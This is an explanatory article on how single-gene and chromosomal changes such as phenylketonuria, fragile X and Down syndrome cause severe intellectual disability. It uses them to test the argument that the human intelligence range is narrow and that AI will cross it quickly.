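# Severe cognitive impairment from single-gene and chromosomal changes, and what it shows about small differences between brains

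## What do genetic disorders of cognition have to do with the width of the human range?

Intellectual disability is a lifelong impairment of reasoning and learning that begins in childhood, with an IQ below about 70 and difficulty in everyday functioning. In *Clinical Characteristics of Intellectual Disabilities* (2015), the US National Academies list lead exposure, alcohol during pregnancy, iodine deficiency, infections and birth complications as causes, and give genetic factors a major role. Some of the genetic changes are physically very small. Phenylketonuria comes from a fault in the gene for one enzyme, and fragile X syndrome from the silencing of one gene on the X chromosome. Down syndrome comes from an extra copy of a small chromosome, which is a larger change but still a small part of the whole genome.

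Humans have about twenty thousand protein-coding genes, and a change in just one of them may be the reason one sister becomes a research chemist while the other never learns to speak. The sisters' DNA also differs in a great many other places, as siblings' DNA does, but those differences alone would probably have left both sisters somewhere in the ordinary range. A physically tiny change can therefore separate two people by nearly the whole width of human ability, which raises the question of whether that width is itself small.

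### The narrow-range argument

The question comes up in the debate on how fast artificial intelligence will advance, mostly because of a chart that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, describes in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He writes that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. His own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, with the two humans almost at the same point, and extends far to the right. Yudkowsky argues that both humans have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that whatever genetic differences set Einstein apart are "engine tweaks". He considers the distance between them "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and far smaller than the distance from either of them to the chimpanzee.

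The narrow-range argument builds on this. Human brains are nearly alike, so little design work separates the least able human from the most able. Engineers who have built a machine at the lower level should therefore need little more work to reach the higher one, and AI should pass through the human range quickly. Yudkowsky's essay does not itself take the last step, since its main concern is how much room there is above Einstein. AI Impacts, in *The range of human intelligence*, describes the step as one that such arguments sometimes add. (AI Impacts is a research group that Katja Grace co-founded to study the course of AI development.)

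Forecasters care about the width of the human range because it affects how much warning people get. An AI at the low end of human ability is already useful and worth money. An AI well beyond the high end could be dangerous if its makers have got its goals wrong. People can use the time between the two to find faults, write rules and change course, and they could do far more of this in ten years than in two months.

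### Performance distance and design distance

At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the chart, telling Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. They may have disagreed because Hofstadter was thinking of what Einstein could do, while Yudkowsky was mostly thinking of how Einstein's brain was built.

Performance distance is how much two minds differ in what they can do. Design distance is how much work it takes to get from building one mind to building the other. One distance can be large while the other is small, as with cars. A petrol car and an electric car may have the same top speed, so their performance distance on that measure is zero, but a factory that makes one would have to redesign most of the vehicle to make the other. A mechanic who retunes the petrol engine may make the car a good deal faster in an afternoon, which is a large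 performance distance but a small design distance.

The width of the human range can mean a difference in performance or a difference in design, and neither has a proper unit. AI Impacts concedes that no general measure of performance covers all possible minds, and it also uses "development effort" informally. Yudkowsky's essay uses both senses. His term "brain-design-distance" is plainly about design, but his remark that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the "village idiot" is about performance as a chimpanzee would see it.

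With the two distances separated, the narrow-range argument comes apart into three claims:

- Small physical changes can cause large changes in ability.
- The human range is small in design distance.
- AI will cross the human range fast.

A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. Genetic disorders are direct evidence about how physical changes affect ability, because doctors can identify the change and test the person. Conclusions about design distance require a further assumption about how hard it is to *find* a change that helps, and here AI Impacts objects that breaking a machine is easier than improving one. The forecast about AI requires still more assumptions, because engineers do not build AI the way evolution built brains, and because the speed of progress also depends on money, data and computing power.

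### What IQ measures, and where it stops measuring

Most of the evidence on ability consists of IQ scores. The National Academies define intelligence as a general mental capacity that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. An IQ test samples this capacity with short tasks. The fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet, a standard IQ test, has ten subtests. Reasoning, knowledge, number skills, visual-spatial processing and working memory each have two, one that uses words and one that mostly doesn't.

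A raw count of right answers means little by itself, so the test's publisher gives the test to a large sample of the population (4,800 people for the Stanford–Binet) and compares each later test-taker with people of the same age in that sample. It then converts the result to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15 points. An IQ of 70 is therefore two SDs below the mean, and on a bell curve about 2.3% of people score lower.

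An IQ score shows how a person ranks against others and how unusual that rank is, but it cannot by itself show how far apart two people are in performance. Someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the ability of someone with an IQ of 70, and the step from 70 to 100 may not cover as much ability as the step from 100 to 130.

At the very low end, IQ tests have trouble even ranking people. Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, point out that most IQ tests give no score below 40. The easiest questions are still too hard for some people, and the samples used to set the norms include few people with intellectual disability. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, about three people in 100,000 would score four or more SDs below the mean, so a sample of 4,800 would be expected to contain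 about 0.15 of a person at that level.

Sansone and colleagues studied 311 people aged 3 to 38 with fragile X syndrome or autism, all with IQs under 70. Among those with IQs in the 40s, 82.6% of subtest scores were at the floor, the lowest score the test allows. The figure was 37.1% for IQs in the 50s and 20.0% for IQs in the 60s. The study included only people with at least one floor score, so these percentages are higher than they would be among everyone with an intellectual disability. The loss of information is still large. On one subtest, any raw score from 0 to 24 earned the same bottom score.

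Their remedy was to go back to the raw points and work out how far each person really was from others of the same age:

z = (raw score − mean for that age) / SD for that age

Suppose a ten-year-old scores 10 points on the non-verbal reasoning subtest. Ten-year-olds in the publisher's sample average 24.31 points, with an SD of 3.37, so the child's z-score is (10 − 24.31) / 3.37, or about −4.25. The ordinary scoring stops at −3, so it would have placed this child more than one SD too high.

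The differences that reappear this way seem to be real. The new scores predicted everyday functioning, and results on a separate puzzle test, somewhat better than the old scores did. Sansone and colleagues also describe a nine-year-old with autism, whom they call Alex, and a nineteen-year-old with fragile X syndrome, whom they call Jake. Both had an IQ of 40 and a floor score on every subtest, so their old scores were identical. Yet Alex scored 61 on a standard scale of everyday skills and Jake scored 32, and the rescored subtests showed quite different strengths and weaknesses.

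*Inclusion of Individuals With Neurodevelopmental Disorders in Norm-Referenced Language Assessments* reports that many standard tests have no norms for scores more than three or four standard deviations below the mean, and connects this with recent failures of drug trials in genetic syndromes. If a treatment helps someone who remains below the lowest normed score, their score will not change.

### The grades of intellectual disability

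Clinicians divide intellectual disability into four grades. The shares in the table, and the IQ bands for the two milder grades, come from the National Academies' *Mental Disorders and Disabilities Among Low-Income Children* (2015). The IQ bands for the two more severe grades come from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

| Grade | Approximate IQ | Share of cases | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
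| Mild | 50–69 | 85% | Learns more slowly; can live independently with a little support |
| Moderate | 36–49 | 10% | Manages self-care and familiar journeys with moderate support |
| Severe | 20–35 | 3.5% | Often understands speech but may say only a few words; needs supervision |
| Profound | below 20 | about 1.5% (the remainder) | Communicates very little; needs close care and often has physical disabilities |

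The IQ bands are less exact than they look. Two of the four lie entirely below 40, where most tests give no score. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, grades severity by adaptive functioning, which is how a person copes with communication, social life and practical tasks. The State of North Dakota's *Diagnosing Intellectual Disability* (2017) explains that the manual does this because adaptive functioning determines how much support someone needs and because IQ measures are less valid in the lower range. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, uses both intellect and adaptive behaviour, and puts severe disability at roughly four or more SDs below the mean. The ICD-11 text that World Of Taxonomy reproduces under *Disorder of intellectual development, severe* separates severe from profound disability by adaptive behaviour alone, because no existing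 test can reliably tell the two apart.

The number of people with intellectual disability depends on the definition and the country. *An international field study of the ICD-11 behavioural indicators* (Lemay, Kogan and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates from 0.62% to 3.00% of the world's population. Most of these cases are mild, and the puzzle of the two sisters is about the few per cent that are most severe.

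### Genes, copies and variants

DNA is a long chain of four chemical letters. A gene, here, is a stretch of DNA that cells read to make a protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as speeding up reactions, carrying signals and forming the junctions between nerve cells. Humans have about twenty thousand protein-coding genes, though the exact number is a little uncertain. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, compared the three main catalogues and found 21,871 such genes in all, of which the three agreed on 19,268.

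People have two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent. The main exception is the X chromosome, since females have two and males have only one.

A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence. Everyone has millions, and most have no noticeable effect. The smallest kind swaps one letter for another. This may change a single building block of a protein, or it may create a stop signal that makes the cell end the protein early. Cells read the letters of a gene in threes, so adding or removing one letter changes how all the later letters are grouped, which is called a frameshift. A change at a splice site, where the cell joins the coding pieces of a gene together, can do similar harm. *A method to build extended sequence context models of point mutations* groups early stops, frameshifts and splice-site changes as the variants most likely to inactivate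 a gene completely. Geneticists call these loss-of-function variants because they stop one copy of the gene from making a working protein.

Larger changes include copy-number variants, in which a stretch of DNA, often containing several genes, is missing or present in extra copies. Sometimes a whole chromosome is missing or extra. A change of any size may be inherited from a parent or may be de novo, which means that neither parent has it.

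### Why one bad copy sometimes matters

Whether a loss-of-function variant does harm depends heavily on the other copy of the gene. *What are the different ways a genetic condition can be inherited?*, a page on the US National Library of Medicine's public site MedlinePlus, describes the main patterns of inheritance. In a recessive condition such as phenylketonuria, both copies must carry a harmful variant. The parents usually have one altered copy each and no symptoms, because the working copy makes enough protein on its own. Each of their children has a one in four chance of inheriting two altered copies.

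One altered copy of a gene is enough to cause a dominant condition. A person can inherit that copy from a parent, or it can arise as a new (de novo) variant. When a dominant condition causes severe intellectual disability, the variant is usually de novo, because people with severe disability seldom have children.

X-linked conditions, such as fragile X syndrome, involve genes on the X chromosome. A boy has no second copy of these genes, so he is usually affected more severely than a girl with the same variant.

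Gene dosage underlies all three patterns. It is the number of working copies of a gene, which roughly determines how much of the gene's product the body makes. Half the usual amount is enough for many genes, but not for those geneticists call haploinsufficient. Too much can also be harmful, as with the third copy of chromosome 21 in Down syndrome.

Researchers can identify many dosage-sensitive genes without examining patients. They use known mutation rates to estimate how many loss-of-function variants a gene would have by chance across a large group of people, then count how many it actually has. If they expect 40 and find 2, the ratio of observed to expected variants is 0.05. The most likely explanation is that people who lost a copy of the gene died young or had fewer children, which kept removing the variants from the population. A ratio near one means that losing a copy has little effect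 on survival or reproduction. A gene with a low ratio is called a constrained gene.

The method gives sensible answers for genes whose effects are already known. *The mutational constraint spectrum quantified from variation in 141,456 humans* found far fewer loss-of-function variants than chance predicts in known haploinsufficient genes, little or no shortfall in genes for smell receptors, and an intermediate shortfall in genes for recessive conditions. Constraint does not show why losing a copy is harmful, though. A gene may be constrained because the heart needs it, and have nothing to do with learning.

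Not every carrier of a harmful variant has the condition it can cause. Penetrance is the share of carriers who have the condition, so at a penetrance of 80%, eight carriers in ten have it. Expressivity is how strongly the condition shows in those who have it. The Merck Manual notes that both can vary. Two people with the same variant may therefore have different grades of disability, or one may have none. Part of the reason is the rest of their DNA. Ordinary differences in intelligence are polygenic, which means that very many variants each have a small effect, and these variants also influence intelligence in people who carry a damaging one.

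## How does one faulty gene disable learning?

When a loss-of-function variant takes away a protein, several steps lie between that loss and a child never learning to speak. Researchers have traced many of these steps in phenylketonuria, where the missing protein normally works in the liver, and in fragile X syndrome, where it normally works inside neurons.

### Phenylketonuria starts in the liver

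Phenylalanine is one of the twenty amino acids that make up proteins. People get it from meat, milk, eggs and most other foods that contain protein, and they usually eat more of it than the body can use. The liver turns the surplus into another amino acid, tyrosine, using an enzyme called phenylalanine hydroxylase, which is encoded by the PAH gene. The enzyme needs a helper molecule, BH4 (tetrahydrobiopterin), which two of the current drugs supply.

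A child has phenylketonuria (PKU) only when both copies of the PAH gene are faulty. According to *Blood Phenylalanine Control in Paediatric and Adult Centres in the UK*, most harmful variants in the gene swap one amino acid in the enzyme for another, which makes the enzyme fold badly or work slowly. Early stops, frameshifts and splice-site changes also occur. The less active the enzyme is, the higher the blood phenylalanine level. A level above 120 micromoles per litre (µmol/L) is higher than normal, 600 to 1,200 counts as mild PKU, and over 1,200 counts as classical PKU.

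A baby with PKU looks healthy at birth because the mother's enzyme has been clearing phenylalanine for both of them. The baby's phenylalanine level rises over the first weeks as it drinks milk. *Phenylketonuria in Saudi Arabia* reports that untreated people often have an IQ below 50, with epilepsy in roughly a quarter to a half of them, and with hyperactivity and aggression. Their skin and hair tend to be fairer than their relatives' because they have too little tyrosine, which the body uses to make the pigment melanin.

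### Competition at the entrance to the brain

Untreated PKU harms the brain far more than any other organ, probably because of the blood–brain barrier, a layer of cells that controls what passes from the blood into the brain. Phenylalanine crosses it on a transporter called LAT1, which also carries tyrosine, tryptophan, leucine and several other large amino acids. *Large Neutral Amino Acid Supplementation Exerts Its Effect through Three Synergistic Mechanisms* reports that LAT1 normally runs at more than 95% of its capacity and binds phenylalanine especially well. With so little spare capacity, LAT1 carries less of the other amino acids into the brain when it carries more phenylalanine.

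Suppose, for illustration, that phenylalanine takes 30 of every 100 places on the transporter in a healthy person, and the other amino acids take 70. If blood phenylalanine rises twentyfold while blood levels of the others stay the same, the ratio changes from 30:70 to 600:70. Phenylalanine then takes about 90 of every 100 places, leaving about 10 for the others.

The brain therefore has too much phenylalanine and too little of the other amino acids. It makes the signalling chemicals dopamine from tyrosine and serotonin from tryptophan, so it is short of the raw material for both. High phenylalanine also inhibits the enzymes that control how fast the brain makes them, as *Clinical, genetic, and experimental research of hyperphenylalaninemia* describes. The shortage of amino acids probably also slows protein production in the brain.

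Phenylketonuria also damages myelin, the fatty sheath that lets nerve fibres conduct signals quickly. Phenylalanine may block an enzyme that the brain needs to make cholesterol, an ingredient of myelin. In experiments with cells and animals, high phenylalanine also disturbs the connections between neurons and the growth of dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. It is not clear how much each of these effects contributes to the disability. *Genetic etiology and clinical challenges of phenylketonuria* reports that the precise molecular mechanism behind the changes in white and grey matter is unknown, and that most studies have looked at white matter, where the myelin is, and few at grey matter.

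Some people with untreated PKU never develop an intellectual disability. In *Can untreated PKU patients escape from intellectual disability?*, van Vliet, van Wegberg and colleagues (2018) collected 59 published cases of people who had a phenylalanine level of at least 1,200 µmol/L and were not diagnosed before the age of seven, yet had an IQ of 80 or more. Two had an IQ of at least 120. Early studies estimated that this happens in 1–2% of people with PKU, but more recent calculations based on screening pregnant women put the figure closer to 10%. Even so, at least 19 of the 59 had other neurological, psychological or behavioural symptoms.

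Many of these people had the fair skin and blond hair typical of untreated PKU, so whatever protected them probably acted at the blood–brain barrier or in the brain itself. In two of them, scans showed very little phenylalanine in the brain despite the high level in their blood, which suggests that less was getting across. Another, whose hyperactivity led to a diagnosis at nine, had a normal IQ and a high level of phenylalanine in the fluid around the brain. Reduced transport cannot explain that case, so there may be more than one kind of protection.

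### Harm to children who do not have PKU

A woman with PKU has two faulty copies of PAH and passes one to every child. The father almost always contributes a working copy, which prevents PKU in the child. But if the mother's phenylalanine is high during pregnancy, it reaches the fetus and can damage its brain, a condition called maternal PKU syndrome.

The damage is often severe. *Impact of pregnancy on inborn errors of metabolism* describes a 1980 survey of published and unpublished cases from treatment centres. Of the children, 92% had an intellectual disability, 73% had an unusually small head and 12% had a heart defect. A 2012 meta-analysis found a lower rate of intellectual disability, 46.9%, probably because it included women with milder forms of the condition, whom the earlier survey left out.

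*An exceptional Albanian family with seven children presenting with dysmorphic features* (Knerr, Zschocke and colleagues, 2005) describes a woman whose PKU was discovered only because of her children's conditions. All seven had intellectual disability and at least one severe malformation. Many of the 59 people who escaped disability were found in a similar way, 19 of them through a child with maternal PKU syndrome. This is one reason why women outnumber men in the collection by 45 to 12. In such families, a mother with PKU and a normal IQ has a child with intellectual disability who carries a working copy of the gene.

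PKU does not harm a child before birth if the mother is healthy, but a mother's untreated PKU can harm a fetus whose own PAH gene is healthy. The harm depends on the level of phenylalanine around the developing brain, and the child's own copies of PAH matter only because they affect that level.

Evidence from treatment during pregnancy supports the same conclusion. *Psychiatric and Cognitive Aspects of Phenylketonuria* cites a study by Waisbren and Azen, who followed 228 children of mothers with PKU or a milder rise in phenylalanine, and 70 comparison children, to age seven. The later in pregnancy a mother brought her phenylalanine under control, the worse her child tended to do (r = −0.61). Women who get control late may also differ in other ways, and poverty and an unstimulating home added to the risk of a low IQ in this study. But across the research as a whole, children whose mothers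 controlled their phenylalanine before pregnancy or very early in it seem to develop normally.

### Screening, diet and IQ

The Norwegian doctor Asbjørn Følling linked the disability to a build-up of phenylalanine in the 1930s. In the 1950s Horst Bickel showed that a diet low in phenylalanine could prevent the worst of the harm, and in the 1960s Robert Guthrie developed a blood test cheap enough to use on every newborn. Most developed countries now screen all babies and start those affected on the diet within days.

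O'Sullivan, Tomazos and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, cite evidence that each four-week delay in starting treatment lowers IQ by about 4 points. The diet is hard to live with because it rules out nearly all foods with natural protein, and several times a day the person has to take a formula containing the amino acids other than phenylalanine.

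O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of people who had started treatment early. Average IQ ranged from 94 to 104 in the eleven studies with overall scores for children on the main IQ test, and from 90 to 107.6 in the nine with such scores for adults. A child with the same faulty gene can therefore have an IQ below 50 or near 100, depending mostly on what they eat in their first years.

On the same test, children with PKU still averaged between 5.2 and 12.9 points lower than their comparison groups, and adults with PKU between 2 and 16.4 points lower. The smallest gap at each age came from a comparison with unaffected siblings, and the largest from a comparison with unrelated people. Siblings share a home and much of their DNA, so they make the fairer comparison, and the effect of well-treated PKU is probably nearer the low end. The review concludes that patients need new drugs, and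 several of its authors work for PTC Therapeutics, the company behind one of those drugs. Its emphasis therefore calls for some care, although the averages come from other people's studies.

Part of the gap correlates with the level of phenylalanine in the blood. *The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria* summarises Waisbren and colleagues' meta-analysis of 40 publications. Each extra 100 µmol/L during childhood was associated with a loss of 1.3 to 3.1 IQ points, and each extra 100 µmol/L in the lifetime average with a loss of 1.9 to 4.1 points. A later study by Hood and colleagues, cited by O'Sullivan and colleagues, found a steeper loss of 5 points per 100 µmol/L. It also found that variation in the level predicted IQ better than the average did.

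These slopes come from treated patients, and the lifetime figure covers only levels between 394 and 666 µmol/L. Extending it to 1,200 µmol/L, where classical PKU begins, would predict a loss of 15 to 33 points compared with someone at 400. Untreated people often lose 50 or more, perhaps partly because many of them have levels well above 1,200. Timing may explain the rest, since an untreated child has high phenylalanine during the months when the brain is growing fastest.

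The safe level of phenylalanine probably changes with age. Another meta-analysis in the European guidelines, by Albrecht and colleagues, compared 509 patients with 433 controls on tests of mental speed. It predicted no difference between the groups at levels up to about 320 µmol/L for children aged 7 to 13, and up to about 570 µmol/L for teenagers. American guidelines recommend 120 to 360 µmol/L for life, while European guidelines allow up to 600 µmol/L after the age of twelve, except in pregnancy.

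Two children with the same blood phenylalanine level can have different IQs, and genes other than PAH may be part of the reason. In *Proteasomal activity and disease outcome in phenylketonuria patients*, Bik-Multanowski, Bobis-Wozowicz and colleagues (2025) looked at a common variant in the gene for LAT1, which transports phenylalanine into the brain. The 39 treated children who carried the variant scored 0.47 SD higher than the 42 who did not, or about 7 IQ points, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The carriers had also had somewhat lower phenylalanine, with a median of 250 µmol/L against 310, but on Waisbren's slopes that would account for only 1 to 3 of the 7 points. In high phenylalanine, the carriers' cells made more of the transporter, which is odd because a protective variant might be expected to make less. The variant is only an interesting lead until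 someone repeats the study in a larger group.

### Drug treatment in 2026

Sapropterin, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2007, is a synthetic form of BH4. It stabilizes the faulty enzyme and increases its activity, so it helps only people who have some working enzyme left. *Phenylalanine homeostasis in metabolic disorders* puts this group at about 20–30% of people with PKU, mostly those with milder forms.

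Sepiapterin is a newer drug that cells convert into BH4. It also helps the enzyme fold properly. *Small-Molecule Drugs Approved by the FDA in 2025* dates its American approval, for patients aged one month and older, to 28 July 2025, and regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia authorised it the same year. *From dietary restriction to disease-targeted therapy* (Chandani, Hujjat and colleagues, 2025) reports that phenylalanine fell by an average of 63% in the main trial.

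Pegvaliase is an enzyme that patients inject under the skin every day. It breaks down phenylalanine in place of the faulty enzyme, so it can work in people with no enzyme activity of their own. *Impact of gut probiotic metabolites on phenylketonuria* reports that after two years 61% of treated people had reached phenylalanine levels of 360 µmol/L or less, and 51% had reached 120 µmol/L or less. Pegvaliase can cause anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction. It was at first approved only for adults, but a letter from the FDA (2026) extended approval to patients aged 12 to 17 from 27 February 2026. This followed a trial in adolescents in which the drug lowered phenylalanine significantly more than diet alone, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA approves PALYNZIQ for adolescents with phenylketonuria* (2026).

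These results all concern phenylalanine in the blood, and it is much less certain how much an adult's thinking improves when the level falls. Lubout, van Wegberg and colleagues (2026), in *Lower blood phenylalanine concentrations may be of clinical benefit in adults*, followed eight adults in a trial of sepiapterin. Four had to stop taking sapropterin for a week beforehand. In one of them, a 24-year-old man, phenylalanine rose from 330 to 799 µmol/L that week, and he had headaches, trouble concentrating and more difficulty reading. He felt better the day after he started sepiapterin. Six of the eight adults reported a clear improvement on sepiapterin.

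Everyone in the trial knew what they were taking, and Lubout and colleagues collected participants' own accounts without testing their thinking, so expectation may explain part of the effect. Lubout and colleagues cite a blinded trial in which Trepp and colleagues raised the phenylalanine intake of adults with PKU and found a change only in sustained attention. But most of those adults started from higher levels, where a further rise may make less difference. Bik-Multanowski and colleagues give the usual view that a few days of high phenylalanine cause temporary problems, while long or repeated periods cause permanent damage. Lowering phenylalanine with a drug in adulthood cannot undo the disruption to brain growth in infancy.

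### Fragile X syndrome silences an intact gene

Fragile X syndrome involves no poison in the blood. The trouble lies in FMR1, a gene on the X chromosome, near the start of which the three letters CGG repeat over and over. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and it can grow when a mother passes the gene to her child. Kim, Hessl and colleagues (2019), in *Association between IQ and FMR1 protein (FMRP)*, use these thresholds:

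| CGG repeats | Name | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 45 | Normal | Normal amount of protein |
| About 45–54 | Grey zone | Little or none |
| 55–200 | Premutation | Often somewhat less protein |
| Above 200 | Full mutation | Little or no protein, because the cell usually silences the gene |

The repeats lie outside the part of the gene that encodes the protein, so in most people with fragile X the instructions for the protein are intact. But once there are more than about 200 repeats, the cell usually attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to them and to the nearby DNA that switches the gene on. After this process, called methylation, the cell makes no messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene that it needs to build the protein. It therefore makes little or no FMRP, the protein that FMR1 encodes.

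Kim and colleagues describe a ten-year-old boy whose case shows that the damage comes from losing the protein's function, not from the long repeat itself. He had 21 repeats, a normal number, but a single-letter change in the part of FMR1 that codes for the protein. His cells made normal amounts of FMRP, but it apparently did not work, and he had an IQ of 40.

### What FMRP does at synapses

Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses, and learning depends on strengthening some synapses and weakening others. Lasting changes need new proteins. A neuron can have thousands of synapses, many of them far from the cell body, so it keeps messenger RNA near them and makes some of the proteins there when signals arrive.

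FMRP attaches to many of these messenger RNAs. It affects where the cell carries them, how long they last and when the cell builds proteins from them, and it often slows protein production. Without FMRP, a synapse keeps making proteins that it should make only at certain moments.

Mark Bear, Kimberly Huber and Stephen Warren built on this in 2004 with the mGluR theory. Glutamate is the brain's main excitatory signal, and one of its receptors, mGluR5, triggers protein synthesis at the synapse. Some of the new proteins weaken the synapse, a process called long-term depression. The theory is that FMRP normally limits this protein synthesis, so without FMRP every signal through mGluR5 has too strong an effect.

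The idea came from work on mice that lack the gene. In 2002, Huber and colleagues found that these mice had exaggerated long-term depression in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. In 2007, Gül Dölen and colleagues tested the theory by breeding mice that had no FMRP and only half the usual amount of mGluR5. If too much signalling through mGluR5 was causing the trouble, reducing the receptor should help. Protein synthesis and the number of synaptic connections did move back towards normal, and the mice had fewer seizures. The males still had enlarged testes, another feature of the syndrome, so the receptor does not account for everything. Mice are also a limited guide to human intellect, and drugs based on the theory have so far helped people much less than mice.

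Some of the changes are visible under a microscope. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs along a neuron's branches. A developing brain makes too many of them and later prunes the surplus. According to *FMRP Levels in Human Peripheral Blood Leukocytes Correlates with Intellectual Disability*, both this pruning and the maturing of synapses require FMRP. Without it, the spines are abnormal in density, size and shape, and researchers have found immature synapses in mice and humans. The brain still has the usual regions and kinds of cell, but many of its connections have not developed properly.

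### How IQ follows the amount of FMRP

Gene dosage matters in fragile X in a very direct way. Kim and colleagues measured FMRP in skin cells from 184 people, from people with normal repeats to people with the full mutation, and compared it with their IQs. Above about 70% of the normal amount, more FMRP made no difference. Below that point IQ dropped steeply, along this line:

IQ = 54.5 + 89 × FMRP

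FMRP is given here as a fraction of the normal average. At 0.34, about a third of the normal amount, the line gives an IQ of 85. At 0.17, it gives 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. The expected IQ at half the normal amount is about 99, so the brain normally seems to have much more FMRP than it needs.

The lower part of the line is based on few people. Of the 184 people, 130 had a premutation and only nine, eight of them male, had a full mutation without any shorter repeats. Among those eight males, the one with the most FMRP, at 21% of normal, had an IQ of 70, and the other seven had IQs from 40 to 62.

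Measurements in patients with a diagnosis look worse. Schmitt, Will and colleagues (2023), in *A Paradigm Shifting View of Intellectual Disability*, tested 51 males and 29 females with fragile X syndrome, using a rescoring that continues below the usual floor, like the one Sansone and colleagues recommend. The males had an average IQ of 27.6 and the females 69.1, though the females ranged from 11.6 to 106.9. The difference between the sexes comes from the second X chromosome. Early in development, each cell of a female switches off one of her two X chromosomes at random, so a girl with one full mutation has some cells that make FMRP and some that do not.

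The male average is far below the 54.5 that Kim and colleagues' line gives for someone with no FMRP. Much of that difference probably comes from scoring, because the line is based on ordinary IQ scores, which don't go below about 40.

Scoring is a less convincing explanation for the females. They had on average 66% as much FMRP in their blood as the comparison group. Kim and colleagues' line predicts an IQ of more than 110 at that level, but the females averaged 69. One plausible reason is that the average doesn't show how the protein is distributed among cells. A person with a premutation may have somewhat less FMRP in every cell, whereas a girl with a full mutation may have a normal amount in two-thirds of her cells and none in the rest. A brain in which a third of the neurons lack the protein may well work worse than one in which every neuron has two-thirds of the normal amount. The two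 studies also used different tissues, blood in one and skin in the other, and neither could measure FMRP in the brain. Kim and colleagues' figures are best used to understand the shape of the relation, not to estimate how much FMRP a particular child's brain would need.

Some males also have a mixture of cells, which geneticists call mosaicism. They may have a full mutation in some cells and a premutation in others, or the same long repeat may carry methyl groups in some cells and not in others. These males make some FMRP, which seems to help. In *Clinical and molecular implications of mosaicism in FMR1 full mutations*, IQ fell as methylation increased and rose with the amount of FMRP in skin cells. The same trend in blood cells was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suspect that most men previously reported to have a full mutation and a normal IQ were mosaics whose shorter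 repeats the tests had missed.

Studies disagree on whether the amount of the gene's product predicts IQ among males in general. Schmitt and colleagues found a clear correlation between FMRP and IQ in females (r = 0.54) but only a weak one in males (r = 0.23), which could easily be due to chance. *A sensitive and reproducible qRT-PCR assay detects physiological relevant trace levels* reports a similar split for the gene's messenger RNA, with a correlation of 0.80 in females and 0.19 in males. But *Incomplete silencing of full mutation alleles in males with fragile X syndrome* found that males with more of the messenger RNA did have higher IQs. Most males with a full mutation have almost no FMRP, and a correlation can't appear without variation, so a study's result will depend on how many partly silenced males it includes.

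Among males with hardly any of the protein FMRP, Schmitt and colleagues report a mean IQ of 25 and an SD of 16, which is about as much variation as in the general population. Losing the protein seems to have lowered the whole distribution by about 75 points without narrowing it, and something other than FMRP must account for the remaining differences.

### From one gene to the whole brain

The PKU gene acts outside the brain. A fault in it harms thinking only because the liver fails to break down phenylalanine, which then reaches the brain through the blood in large amounts, so a diet low in phenylalanine can prevent most of the damage. FMRP, by contrast, is a protein that nearly every neuron makes for itself. No diet can supply it, so a treatment would have to reach the neurons or compensate for the missing protein.

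In both disorders, a small fault has widespread effects. Phenylalanine enters the brain wherever there are blood vessels and affects myelin, protein synthesis and several signalling chemicals. FMRP controls many other proteins at a vast number of synapses. Yudkowsky's phrase "engine tweaks" is a fair description of the change to the DNA, which in PKU may be one altered letter in each copy of a gene, but it describes the resulting brain poorly. That brain still has its cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, as he would expect, yet it differs from an unaffected brain in billions of places.

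## How does an extra or missing piece of chromosome lower intelligence?

In phenylketonuria and fragile X syndrome, the body lacks a working version of one protein. In Down syndrome, the genes on the extra chromosome are normally intact and their proteins work, but cells make too much of these proteins because they have three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. The resulting imbalance with other proteins is enough to lower IQ by about 50 points.

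### How a third chromosome 21 arises

Most human cells have 46 chromosomes, in 23 pairs. An egg or sperm should receive one chromosome from each pair, but sometimes it receives both copies of chromosome 21, an error called nondisjunction. The embryo then has two copies from one parent and one from the other. According to *Immune Dysregulation and the Increased Risk of Complications and Mortality*, the error usually happens in the egg. It becomes more likely as the mother gets older, though nobody knows exactly why.

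Down syndrome occurs in about one in 700 live births, according to *From the lab to the people*. About 95% of people with the condition have a complete, separate extra copy of chromosome 21. In about 3%, the extra copy is attached to another chromosome. Another 1–2% are mosaics, who have the extra copy in only some of their cells and tend to have fewer features of the syndrome, according to *Understanding the genetic mechanisms and cognitive impairments in Down syndrome*. Fewer than 1% have an extra copy of only part of the chromosome.

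Chromosome 21 is the smallest human chromosome, with about 1.5% of the genome. It has 225 to 233 protein-coding genes by recent counts, just over 1% of the human total.

### What half as much again does to a cell

Three copies of a gene should make 1.5 times as much product as two. Measurements come close to this for DYRK1A, the chromosome 21 gene that learning researchers have studied most. *Down syndrome and DYRK1A overexpression* cites about 1.4 times the normal activity in blood-derived cells from people with Down syndrome, and about 1.6 times the normal amount of protein in the brains of mice with a similar condition. The effects also spread beyond chromosome 21, because some of its genes influence genes elsewhere. *New Molecular and Organelle Alterations Linked to Down Syndrome Heart Disease* describes changes in gene activity across the genome.

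Too much of a working protein can do harm because many proteins work in groups that need their members in the right proportions, and others control how fast a process runs. DYRK1A encodes an enzyme that changes the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Many of those proteins help to control cell division, the shape of neurons and the formation of synapses. *Skeletal health in DYRK1A syndrome* describes how, in one kind of mouse with too much of the enzyme, stem cells in the cerebellum spend longer in the phase before they copy their DNA, and they produce fewer neurons.

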